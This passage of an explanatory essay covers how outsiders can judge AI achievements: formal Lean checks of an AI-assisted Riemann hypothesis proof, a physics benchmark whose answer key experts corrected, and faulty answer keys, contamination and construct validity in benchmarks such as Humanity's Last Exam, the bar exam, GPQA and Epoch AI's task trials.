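For a million, this limit is about 550. Conversely, a limit of this kind for all large x would imply the hypothesis. A Lean proof of the limit would therefore also prove the hypothesis, and its statement wouldn't mention the zeta function. Sutherland tested whether Alpöge's proof also yields statements equivalent to the hypothesis, and Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that people have since verified some of its consequences for the primes by computer.

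After the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July, approval by Lean's official kernel and nanoda alone would have left some doubt. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that Alpöge's code also passed con-leche and con-ron, checkers that each have their own correctness proof. Those proofs don't rule out every fault in the computer that runs the checkers, but many people used different computers.

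Volunteers used software to delete everything the main theorems didn't need, but this removed only about 8% of the code. To get down to 76,000 lines, Sernau's team had to replace some parts with new arguments, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. If the first proof had accidentally hit an unknown bug in some kernel, the rewritten one probably wouldn't have hit the same bug. The two proofs aren't fully independent, though, because Claude wrote both. The short version also compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, while the original needed 21 hours on a powerful rented one, so many more people can repeat the check.

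The proof covers all Dirichlet L-functions but not the wider families that mathematicians sometimes include in the "generalised Riemann hypothesis". On November 29 the company Axiom announced an extension to some of those families. Axiom's code also compiles, but it assumes three results as extra axioms, and someone still has to confirm that these match the published theorems they are meant to represent.

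### The critic who said the code did not prove the hypothesis

On the day of the release, a critic announced a potentially fatal flaw in the proof. Two days after the certification, the critic posted a preprint and wrote that the code "does not prove Riemann". Singal (2026) found that accounts with as many as 264,000 followers shared the critic's claims, and Gary Marcus, a well-known academic sceptic of AI, helped to spread them. Most readers faced Goldman's novice/expert problem with two rival experts, because they couldn't follow either side's arguments about definitions and compiled code.

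The objection concerned the mathematical content of some definitions used in the proof, according to Onedio's *Riemann Hipotezi'ni Yapay Zekâ mı İspatladı, Matematikçi Ne Yaptı?* (2026). A strange definition matters much more in the theorem's statement than inside the proof, where it can mislead readers but can't make the theorem false. Suppose an author defines "prime" in a way that picks out the odd numbers. Whatever the author then proves about these "primes" is true of odd numbers. To conclude anything about Mathlib's primes, the author has to prove a link between the two definitions, and the kernel will reject a false link.

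The Lean and Mathlib communities' statement answers the objection on this point. In it, they certify both the proof and the way the hypothesis is stated, and say that the code depends directly only on Mathlib. To refute that, the critic would have had to find a fault in Mathlib's definitions or in the kernels.

### The same critic on Connes' conjecture

The critic had made a similar argument in August 2026 about one of the ten results OpenAI released that summer, and that time it was harder to dismiss.

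A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. Mathematicians can build an algebra from any group, and two different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Alain Connes conjectured around 1980 that this never happens when the groups meet two conditions. The first, called ICC, is that for every element h except the one that does nothing, the products

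g h g⁻¹

include infinitely many different elements as g runs through the group. The second, Kazhdan's property (T), says roughly that if the group acts on a space by rotations and barely moves some direction, there must be a direction that it doesn't move at all.

OpenAI's model constructed two different groups with the same algebra, and 37,000 lines of Lean code proved that both groups met the two conditions. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关* (梦晨, 2026) reported that the critic replied a day later that one of the groups met neither. The first condition, ICC, requires that for every element z except the identity, the product g z g⁻¹ takes infinitely many values as g varies over the group. If z commutes with everything, then g z g⁻¹ = z g g⁻¹ = z, so the product has only one value and the group isn't ICC. The critic argued that the original group had such elements, and that the code's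 lemmas dealt with a transformed version of the group.

The critic offered three possible explanations:

- The code's version of property (T) isn't Kazhdan's.
- The code proves the conditions for part of the group and credits them to the whole.
- The group in the code isn't the one in OpenAI's explanatory document.

The kernel would have caught the error in the second explanation, since a proof about part of a group doesn't count as a proof about all of it. If the third is right, the document is wrong, but the groups in the code still refute the conjecture, much as the Navier–Stokes theorem holds despite the mismatch with its paper. Only the first explanation, an unfaithful definition, would mean the disproof fails. The critic suggested this but didn't show it, so the disproof stands unless someone does. A specialist can check by reading the definitions behind the final theorem rather than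 all 37,000 lines.

The critic also wrote the objections in Lean. The preprint's abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on Mastodon in September, says that this code compiles without errors or gaps and that the conjecture "remains open". But if the kernel is sound, it can't accept two contradictory proofs, so the critic's code and OpenAI's must be about different groups or different definitions. Compiling doesn't show whose definitions are right.

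### What a lay reader could have used

A reader who relied only on the experts' interests, one of Goldman's five sources, would have wrongly sided with the critic about the Riemann proof. Anthropic had just raised over $100 billion by selling shares, and the announcement came a day after the shares began trading. Alpöge acknowledged an obvious cynical explanation but said it was wrong. The organisations behind Lean had a different interest, because certifying a false proof of the most famous problem in mathematics would have badly damaged Lean's reputation.

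The arguments themselves weren't much help. In August the critic had listed the line numbers where each group and theorem appeared in OpenAI's code, and a list like that looks careful to anyone who can't read the code.

The number of supporters could help a reader only if the reader asked what they had done. Like Goldman's disciples, people who shared the critic's posts without checking the code added no evidence. The dozens who built Alpöge's library would have seen an error message if it hadn't compiled, so their agreement was evidence that the code compiles, but of nothing more.

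Credentials favoured the proof, but establishing this took some effort. The August article called the critic a mathematician in its headline and listed a university research centre as the critic's affiliation. In November the critic's résumé listed current doctoral study in physics. Singal asked the university, and the head of its physics department replied that the critic had received a master's degree there in 2017 and hadn't been a student in the department since December 2017. This was good evidence against relying on the critic's authority, but it couldn't show that the argument was wrong, since a person without a doctorate can find a mistake in a definition.

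Alpöge's track record included a result that people could check without a Lean expert. In July 2026 he and Claude had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. These move points around using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture says that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample fitted into a single post on X, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*, so anyone with basic algebra software could check it. Anthropic had also shown some restraint in August, when it announced that Claude had improved an older result related to the Riemann hypothesis but stressed that the hypothesis itself remained unproved.

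The fact that strangers could repeat the checks, and did, was more informative than any of this. For fourteen years, outsiders to the dispute over Mochizuki's proof have had to choose between experts. Here, a reader only had to find out whether people with no stake in Anthropic had run the code, and whether the statement it checked was the one in Mathlib. Both answers were in news reports within two days.

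### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understood it yet. That included Alpöge, who wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

Several mathematicians were angry about this, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the point of mathematics is the question "why?", which the proof doesn't answer at all. Brian Conrad, who had reported on the Oxford workshop about Mochizuki's theory, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. James Maynard, a Fields medalist, was more hopeful, and thought the proof could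 rank among the greatest of all mathematical results once people understood it. Terence Tao compared what Alpöge and Claude had done to strip-mining and said, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came with a 166-page paper, but Maynard told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans" but might advance the field after serious rewriting. Researchers had hoped that a solution would give them new tools for understanding complicated flows, which a bare yes or no doesn't provide.

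For some purposes, it is enough to know that the hypothesis is true. Mathematicians had proved thousands of theorems by assuming the hypothesis or a generalised version of it. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, which is certain to give the right answer if the hypothesis holds for Dirichlet L-functions. A programmer can now rely on that guarantee without knowing anything about the proof, but a number theorist who wants to adapt the proof's method to another problem needs to know why it works.

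Some understanding of the proof came quickly. Rubinstein has published a 15-step outline of the argument, written with the help of three AI systems. One central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. A much simpler example shows how such a conflict can be useful. A positive whole number divisible by 1,024 can't be smaller than 1,024. So if one argument shows that a whole number, zero or greater, is divisible by 1,024, and another shows that it is below 1,000, the number must be zero. Two other written versions of the proof run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the work on both, and neither has had a full independent review.

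The Clay Mathematics Institute, which includes the hypothesis among its Millennium Prize Problems, has a slower procedure. A solution must normally appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. On November 22 the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as "Unsolved", but only because this procedure hadn't finished. By early December the institute had moved it to a list of "Active problems", according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, a report that credits the proof to the wrong mathematician. Two years of scrutiny are very useful when a proof depends on human readers, but here they will add little to the certainty that the theorem is true. They will still give people time to work out why it is true.

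### How much of the work was Claude's

Alpöge said he chose the direction and Claude did much of the technical work. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that he said he was poorly versed in automorphic forms, the area the proof rests on. He also said that a key idea came from Claude. The proof uses a chain of steps called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be. Conrey doubted that any human had come close to finding such a proof. In October, Tao had thought a solution was unlikely before 2050 and would take a new kind of AI.

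The proof is therefore very strong evidence that Claude can contribute new ideas at the highest level of mathematics when an expert steers it, but much weaker evidence that it could have proved the hypothesis alone. Suppose a system that could prove the hypothesis by itself would certainly succeed with Alpöge's help, while a system that needed the help would succeed half the time. Their joint success is then only twice as likely if Claude didn't need him as if it did, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.

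Clearer records of who did what would help. An August paper on the zeros of the zeta function, Claude (2026), lists Claude as its author. It credits the argument and its verification to the model, and states that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation. Even this doesn't show how much guidance the work needed. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that Alpöge's note describes a research collaboration, and that he supplied no procedure that a member of the public could repeat with a Claude subscription.

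The mathematician Steven Strogatz described Alpöge and Claude as "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". Other mathematicians, including some who have never worked with the model, could test how good it is without Alpöge by trying it on problems of similar difficulty. But Alpöge's announcement didn't say which version of Claude he used.

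## Physics problems where the model corrected the experts' answers

Anyone who doubts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis can check it with Lean. Theoretical physicists have no such check for most of their calculations, which often depend on approximations and numerical work. They test an AI system by comparing its results with an answer key that experts have prepared in advance. In autumn 2026, a group of physicists found that several answers in their own key were wrong, and that the model they had marked down on those problems was right.

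### Fifty unpublished calculations

The test began when Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* reports that the model got it wrong but did better than he expected. Raju and his colleagues then asked specialists for more problems. Each had to relate to current research and have an answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and impossible to look up. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents the resulting 50 problems, which cover 11 areas from fluid flow to black holes.

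Some problems came from research notes, but more often contributors altered a calculation from one of their recent papers. In one problem, the solver has to work out the four-dimensional counterpart of a result from a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime. This requires finding the paper, adapting its equations, and writing a program to solve them numerically. It took Raju, one of the paper's authors, about a day, and the team estimates that other experts would have needed several days. The team also estimates that a typical problem would take a world expert a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. No physicist could have served as a human baseline for the whole test. Tuổi Trẻ's *AI giải đúng 49/50 bài toán* reports that Raju himself could solve only the problems he had contributed.

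A computer marked the answers. If an answer was a formula, the team supplied values for its quantities, along with values for some irrelevant quantities, and asked for the resulting number. Each of the five AI systems attempted the 50 problems once, without hints. With web access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 49 correct final answers at a total cost of $116, Claude Opus 5.5 gave 46, and GLM 5.3, the weakest, gave 21. Without web access, Astra and Opus each gave 46. With only 50 problems and one run, a score of 49 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%.

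All five systems failed the same problem, which shows a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. The intended equation contains a time delay and "fractional" derivatives, and Chandra and colleagues concede that this stretches the meaning of "differential equation". They also stress that physicists have to choose what to calculate, which limits the test's construct validity (how well it measures research ability).

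### How the experts came to change their answers

Astra first scored nearly 90% on the 50 problems. According to Understanding AI, the team showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and Astra replied that the humans had made the mistakes. The team consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their solutions, and each corrected answer agreed with Astra's. The corrections raised Astra's score to 98%, so about five answers changed.

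The experts therefore decided the matter themselves, knowing which answer was the model's. But they had good reason to defend their own work. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin has admitted that one of the faulty solutions was his, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). An expert who can check the disputed step directly is unlikely to give up a correct calculation, so such an admission is much more likely if the solution was wrong than if it was right. Astra's insistence is much weaker evidence, because it would help an outsider only if Astra usually backed down when it was wrong.

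The corrections also allow an unplanned comparison with the experts, who got about five of their own problems wrong, while Astra got one wrong. If the two were equally reliable, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. The experts might also have checked their work more carefully for a journal.

Raju's team openly changed its answer key, which the organisers of First Proof could not do because they had sealed their answers. The team also found two problems that left a convention unspecified, and accepted the AI systems' choices. These changes are reasonable, but the team made them all after seeing the systems' answers.

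### The arithmetic of a faulty answer key

If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect solver scores only 95%. An imperfect model also loses marks for its own mistakes. Write k for the share of questions that the key gets wrong and m for the share that the model gets wrong. If the errors are independent, and the two never make the same mistake, the model's score is

(1 − k) × (1 − m)

With k at 5% and m at 2%, the score is 93.1%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model is right and the key wrong on 0.98 × 50 = 49. The key is right and the model wrong on 0.02 × 950 = 19. Leaving aside the one question that both get wrong, the model is right in 49 of 68 disagreements, or 72%. A weaker model's disagreements with the same key mean something quite different:

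| Model's error rate | Score against the key | Model right, key wrong (per 1,000) | Key right, model wrong (per 1,000) | Share of these disagreements in which the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | 93% | 49 | 19 | 72% |
| 5% | 90% | 48 | 48 | 50% |
| 20% | 76% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 50% | 48% | 25 | 475 | 5% |

When a model disagrees with an answer key, the model is more likely to be right only if it makes fewer mistakes than the key. For decades, people marking students' exams had little reason to consider this. The same condition explains why the physicists needed a system as good as Astra to find their mistakes. If about 10% of their original answers were wrong, GLM would have been right in only about one in fourteen of its disagreements with them, and few experts would redo a day's work at those odds.

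An outsider can't tell from the score which situation applies, because swapping k and m in the formula gives the same result. A model that errs on 5% of questions also scores 93.1% if the key errs on 2%, but then the model is right in only 28% of its disagreements with the key. Someone has to recheck the disputed questions to find out which mistakes are the model's and which are in the key.

### Errors in Humanity's Last Exam

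*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of the same name, with 2,500 questions from a large group of academics. In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI research agents, published an audit of the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. One of its agents searched the literature for evidence about each answer, and independent experts took part in the review. According to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

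The exam's organisers reported a lower figure. In their review of a similar set of questions, experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% under a method closer to FutureHouse's. The two sides were partly measuring different things. An answer can conflict with a published paper because the paper is wrong, and two experts can disagree about a question that has no clear answer. But even at 18%, a perfect solver would score only about 82%.

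The selection method probably made the problem worse. Ríos reports that the organisers designed the exam so that the leading models of the time would fail it, and kept questions on that basis. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and that a model solves 80% of all the questions correctly. It will be marked wrong on nearly all of the 50, even when it is right, and it will actually fail 190 of the other 950. Questions with wrong answers make up 5% of the submissions but about 21% of the questions kept. If the model solves 95%, they make up about half. A good review could have removed them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* says that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully. Raju's team, by contrast, didn't reject problems for being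 solvable by AI.

The physics questions have similar faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 of them closely and found 16 with wrong or unphysical answers, which the researchers reported to the organisers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) judged at least 86 of 202 questions faulty, but its count includes questions that were ambiguous or lacked a necessary assumption.

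One of their examples is simple enough to work through. To one observer, four distant stars all appear to be separated by the same angle. To a second observer, who is moving relative to the first, stars 1 and 2 are 90° apart and star 3 is 135° from both. The question asks for

(1 − cos θ₁₄) ÷ (1 − cos θ₃₄)

where θ₁₄ is the angle that the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ the angle between stars 3 and 4. In special relativity, a change of observer multiplies 1 − cos θ for any pair of stars by two factors, one for each star. All the angles started out equal, so star 4's factor cancels and the ratio depends only on stars 1 and 3. Using star 2 in place of star 4 must therefore give the same ratio, and the question supplies those angles:

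(1 − cos 90°) ÷ (1 − cos 135°) = 1 ÷ (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2

This is about 0.59, which is the answer OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave. The answer key had −√2, or about −1.41. According to the reviewer, whoever wrote the key got the algebra right but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. Even someone who knows no relativity could have rejected the key's answer, because 1 − cos θ is never negative, so the ratio can't be negative either.

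Corrections have produced several versions of Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions, and *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) systematically revises the exam and separates faults in the questions, the answers and the worked solutions. An outsider who reads that a model scored 60% on the exam should find out which version the score is for.

### Re-examining only the model's apparent errors

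Ansari and colleagues audited six physics tests. On four of them, reviewers looked only at the 250 questions where GPT-5.6-Sol's answers had been marked wrong. They attributed 143 of these to the question or its official answer, 95 to marking software that rejected a correct answer, and only 12 to the model. One marking program, for example, gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

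Nobody reviewed the 252 questions that the model had apparently answered correctly. Reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the score, because wrong answers that the model shares with the answer key still count as correct. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, the model and the key share 20 wrong answers because both used a published formula with an error in it. The key has 50 more wrong answers on questions that the model gets right, and the model makes 20 more mistakes of its own. The model first scores 93%. Reviewing the disagreements raises that to 98%, but the model's true score is 96%.

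Deleting faulty questions adds another bias. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the model apparently failed 98 questions, and the reviewers removed 86 of them. Of the 116 questions left, the model had answered 104 correctly at least once in up to five attempts. Its average score rose from 47% on the original questions to 79% on the remaining ones, but some of this increase may come from removing faulty questions only where they had lowered the model's score. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores come from different sets of questions.

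Their audit of CMT-Benchmark, a test on the physics of solids and liquids, largely avoids the problem because experts reviewed all 50 questions, whether or not the model had passed them. They repaired 29 and dropped one. The score still rose from 61% to 87%, so biased selection can't account for most of the improvement on that test.

TheoPhysEval could also contain shared errors, since some contributors used AI tools to help solve their own problems. But its answers are mostly numbers that are hard to guess, and two people who make different mistakes in a long calculation rarely arrive at the same number, so a shared error would usually need a common cause. The team also examined Opus's four failures. Opus failed the trick problem, used the wrong starting data, misjudged how quickly a series converges, and ran out of space before answering. None was a case where Opus was right and both Astra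 and the key were wrong.

### Settling disagreements fairly

A fair review would hide which solution is the model's. The organisers could give a specialist both solutions, rewritten in the same style, and ask which is right. The reviewers of the 250 rejected answers knew which solution was the model's, and they also saw a preliminary review written by AI. Two reviewers examined 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. Most of these disagreements were about whether the question or the marking software was at fault, and only 22 were about whether the model had made a mistake.

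Reviewers should also work out an answer before they see anyone else's. For CritPt, another of the six tests, the official answers weren't public, so the experts had to derive their own. Checking the answer with a second method also helps, because it is less likely to repeat the first one's mistake. For the question about the stars, a programmer could place four stars at equal angles, apply the standard formula for a moving observer, and adjust the observer's velocity until the first three stars appear at the stated angles. The ratio should then be close to 0.59.

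Experts also need to redo at least a random sample of the problems where the model agreed with their answers. TheoPhysEval began with about 45 of these, and redoing them all would take perhaps 45 days of expert time. If experts redid 15 at random and found no mistakes, as many as six of the 45 answers could still plausibly be wrong, because a sample of 15 would miss all six about 7% of the time.

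The supply of suitable problems may run out first. Raju told Understanding AI that there won't be a second version of the test, because the contributors had already given him the hardest problems they could. Karch now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and he gets objections to almost all of them, according to unwire.hk.

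## The bar exam and Epoch AI's own work: from test scores to real ability

Even with a perfect answer key, a test measures only how a system did on that test. Companies usually claim something broader, and the best-known case involves the American bar exam.

### GPT-4 and the top 10%

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to decide who may practise law. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, with just under 160 points for multiple choice and about 140 for writing.

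A percentile is the percentage of people in some group who scored lower, so 298 points can correspond to many percentiles. In 2024 Eric Martínez, then at MIT, published a re-analysis in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. He found that 298 comes out near the 90th percentile if one uses figures from the February exam in Illinois. But many of the people who sit the exam in February are there because they failed it in July, and they score much lower than July's candidates. Martínez estimated where GPT-4 would stand in other groups:

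| Compared with | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, written half |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | Near 90th | – |
| July candidates in Illinois | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The drop in the last row comes from comparing the same GPT-4 answers only with those of people who passed. At the 62nd percentile, GPT-4 did worse than 38 of every 100 first-time candidates. If about 73 of the 100 passed, all 38 were among them, and 38 is 52% of 73. GPT-4 therefore did better than only 48% of the people who passed.

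GPT-4's score of 298 is also uncertain. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but points out that no trained bar examiners had marked the essays by the official guidelines. If the marking was 10 points too generous, and first-time candidates' totals have a standard deviation of 30 points, GPT-4 falls from the 62nd percentile to about the 49th. It would still have passed, because states set the pass mark at around 260 to 270. The essay score would have to be nearly 30 points too high for GPT-4 to fail even in the strictest states. "GPT-4 passed" was therefore a much safer claim than "GPT-4 was in the top 10%", and an outsider could have found the weakness in the second claim by asking which candidates GPT-4 was compared with.

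### Construct validity

Even if GPT-4 had beaten 90% of new lawyers on the bar exam, that wouldn't show it was a better lawyer than they were. Psychologists call an ability that nobody can measure directly, such as legal competence or intelligence, a construct. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure.

A test can have good construct validity for people but not for machines. A vocabulary test gives a fair idea of how much a child has read, because children mostly pick up rare words by reading. A high score from a dictionary app would not be evidence of reading. Similarly, someone who passes the bar exam has usually spent three years at law school and can probably also interview a client or notice that a document is missing. The examiners don't test these skills because they can mostly take them for granted in human candidates, but they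 can't assume that a language model has them.

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows how people can use a test to support claims far removed from its original purpose. David Rein and colleagues published it in 2023 to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They needed questions that experts could answer and capable outsiders couldn't look up. Experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts, who had or were pursuing doctorates in other fields, got 34% after spending more than half an hour on each question with full web access. Guessing would have given 25%.

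Companies began to use GPQA to advertise their models. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), cites Anthropic's description of Claude as having "graduate-level reasoning capabilities". The brief recommends a simple procedure: state exactly what someone is claiming, state what the test measured, and ask whether the evidence connects the two. High arithmetic accuracy, for example, supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not the claim that it is intelligent. The brief applies the procedure to three claims that people might base on a high GPQA score:

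| Claim | What GPQA leaves out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Little | Mostly supported |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Other sciences, and questions without answer options | Needs more evidence |
| It has general graduate-level reasoning ability | Reasoning outside science, such as philosophy or logic puzzles | Largely unsupported |

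This procedure suits outsiders, because they can notice that GPQA covers three sciences without knowing any of them. Judging how much the omissions matter is harder, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings subjective. An unsupported claim can also be true. The brief warns against concluding from success on Mathematical Olympiad problems that an AI system reasons like an expert mathematician. That warning was sensible in September 2025, but a reader who took it to mean that AI couldn't do expert mathematics would have been badly surprised by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis fourteen months later.

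The companies seem to report their GPQA scores accurately. Epoch AI compared companies' reported scores for top models with the results of its own tests and found no significant differences. Its standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it could have missed a difference of 4 or 5 points, but that is much smaller than the gap between doing well on multiple-choice questions and reasoning well in general.

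### Memorised questions and reworded ones

A high score is also less informative if the model has seen the questions before. Testers call this contamination, and it is similar to the leaks that troubled early AI forecasters. The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI commissioned more than 1,200 school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about as well on both.

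Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in problems from the same public set, and found that models did worse when only the numbers changed. Scores fell much more when they added an irrelevant remark. In a problem about counting kiwis, they added that five were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted five. An outsider can run this test without knowing the right answer, as with the consistency checks on AI forecasters. But these models were from 2024, and their mistakes are weak evidence about current ones.

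A newer test used the video game Slay the Spire. The game came out nearly a decade ago, so AI models have trained on a lot of writing about how to win it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that researchers therefore also had models play the sequel, which came out only this year. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel, whose hardest setting is easier. Top human players win about 85% in the original and 95% in the sequel. Astra was well behind them in both games, but it was no further behind in the sequel, which it knew less about, so memory can't explain most of its skill.

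Companies that rank models increasingly keep their questions secret. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis raised the share of private tests in its index from 20% to 45% within about a week, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. It also dropped GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, because models were scoring too close to the maximum. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities* gives Anthropic's score as 94%, or about 12 wrong answers, some of which may be mistakes in the answer key. Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61 at the start of that week, and the two were tied at 53 by the end. Only the mix of tests had changed, and an outsider who saw just one of the rankings would not have known how much it depended on that mix.

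### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

An evaluator can give the model the actual job instead of asking whether a test measures the right ability. Epoch AI tried this with its own work on AI progress.

In an October 2026 round, Epoch AI set six models 11 tasks, which included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, roughly the information a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Staff then judged the work by the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score as the share of a task's checklist requirements that the work met, and explains that only 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over.

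In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports the results for six models in November. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

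On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts, and had trouble identifying which of their findings mattered. When they compared their own output with better work by humans, they preferred their own. In the October round, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart with too much information, while an Epoch designer drew a simple one. A multiple-choice test could not catch mistakes like these, because it supplies the question and the answers to consider.

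A model that averages 82% may still rarely meet all of a task's requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 14% of the time. At 65% per requirement, it does so about 1% of the time. Hong and colleagues add that the models may be earning their points on the easier requirements. They found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

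### How much weight eleven tasks can bear

A model that could do 24% of such tasks to Epoch's standard would still fail all 11 about 5% of the time. Failing all 11 is therefore good evidence that a model can't do most such tasks, but not that it can't do any. The measured gap between two models is even less certain. If the gap varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average gap of 17 points over 11 tasks would be compatible with a true gap anywhere from almost zero to more than 30 points.

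Epoch also removes tasks that models have learned to do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks makes sense for tracking what is left to automate, but it pushes the results towards failure and makes the headline "No model met the standard on any task" more striking than it would have been with the chart task included.

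And Epoch is one small organisation whose staff know AI research very well. Models can rank differently on other people's work. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which another model had taken over. OpenAI has an interest in that comparison, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranks Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, while calling it bad at software engineering. But thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports that a 30-person team at the media company Every tried Astra on its own coding, writing and design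 work, and nobody who tried it switched back to it.

These results can all be right. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows how a single score obscures such differences. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 were two points apart on Epoch's overall index, but Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version and trailed Fable by three points on the software version. A buyer who used the overall score to choose a model for software engineering would choose the wrong one.

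### What the people who need the work can tell an outsider

Epoch's graders had to decide whether to use the model's work. If they accepted bad work, they would have to fix it later, and if they rejected good work, they would have to do it themselves unnecessarily. This gave them a reason to be accurate that people who write benchmark questions don't have. They may also have had a reason to conclude that AI can't replace them. But they handed over the chart-making when a model became good enough, which is better evidence of fairness than any assurance from them.

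The verdict is also easier to understand than a GPQA score, which needs interpreting. Someone who knows nothing about data centres can understand "We would have sent this back" as well as a specialist can. Outsiders still have to trust the graders' expertise, but not for everything, because anyone can compare the two charts and see which one is cluttered.

Even an impressive demonstration is less informative than this. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In one test, he told it to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments, and designed a newsletter for equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects. This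 is remarkable, but the sales reps are best placed to judge the newsletter, by deciding whether to subscribe. Mollick also says that the model still falls well behind humans in parts of many tasks, so he and Epoch disagree less than the word "almost" suggests.

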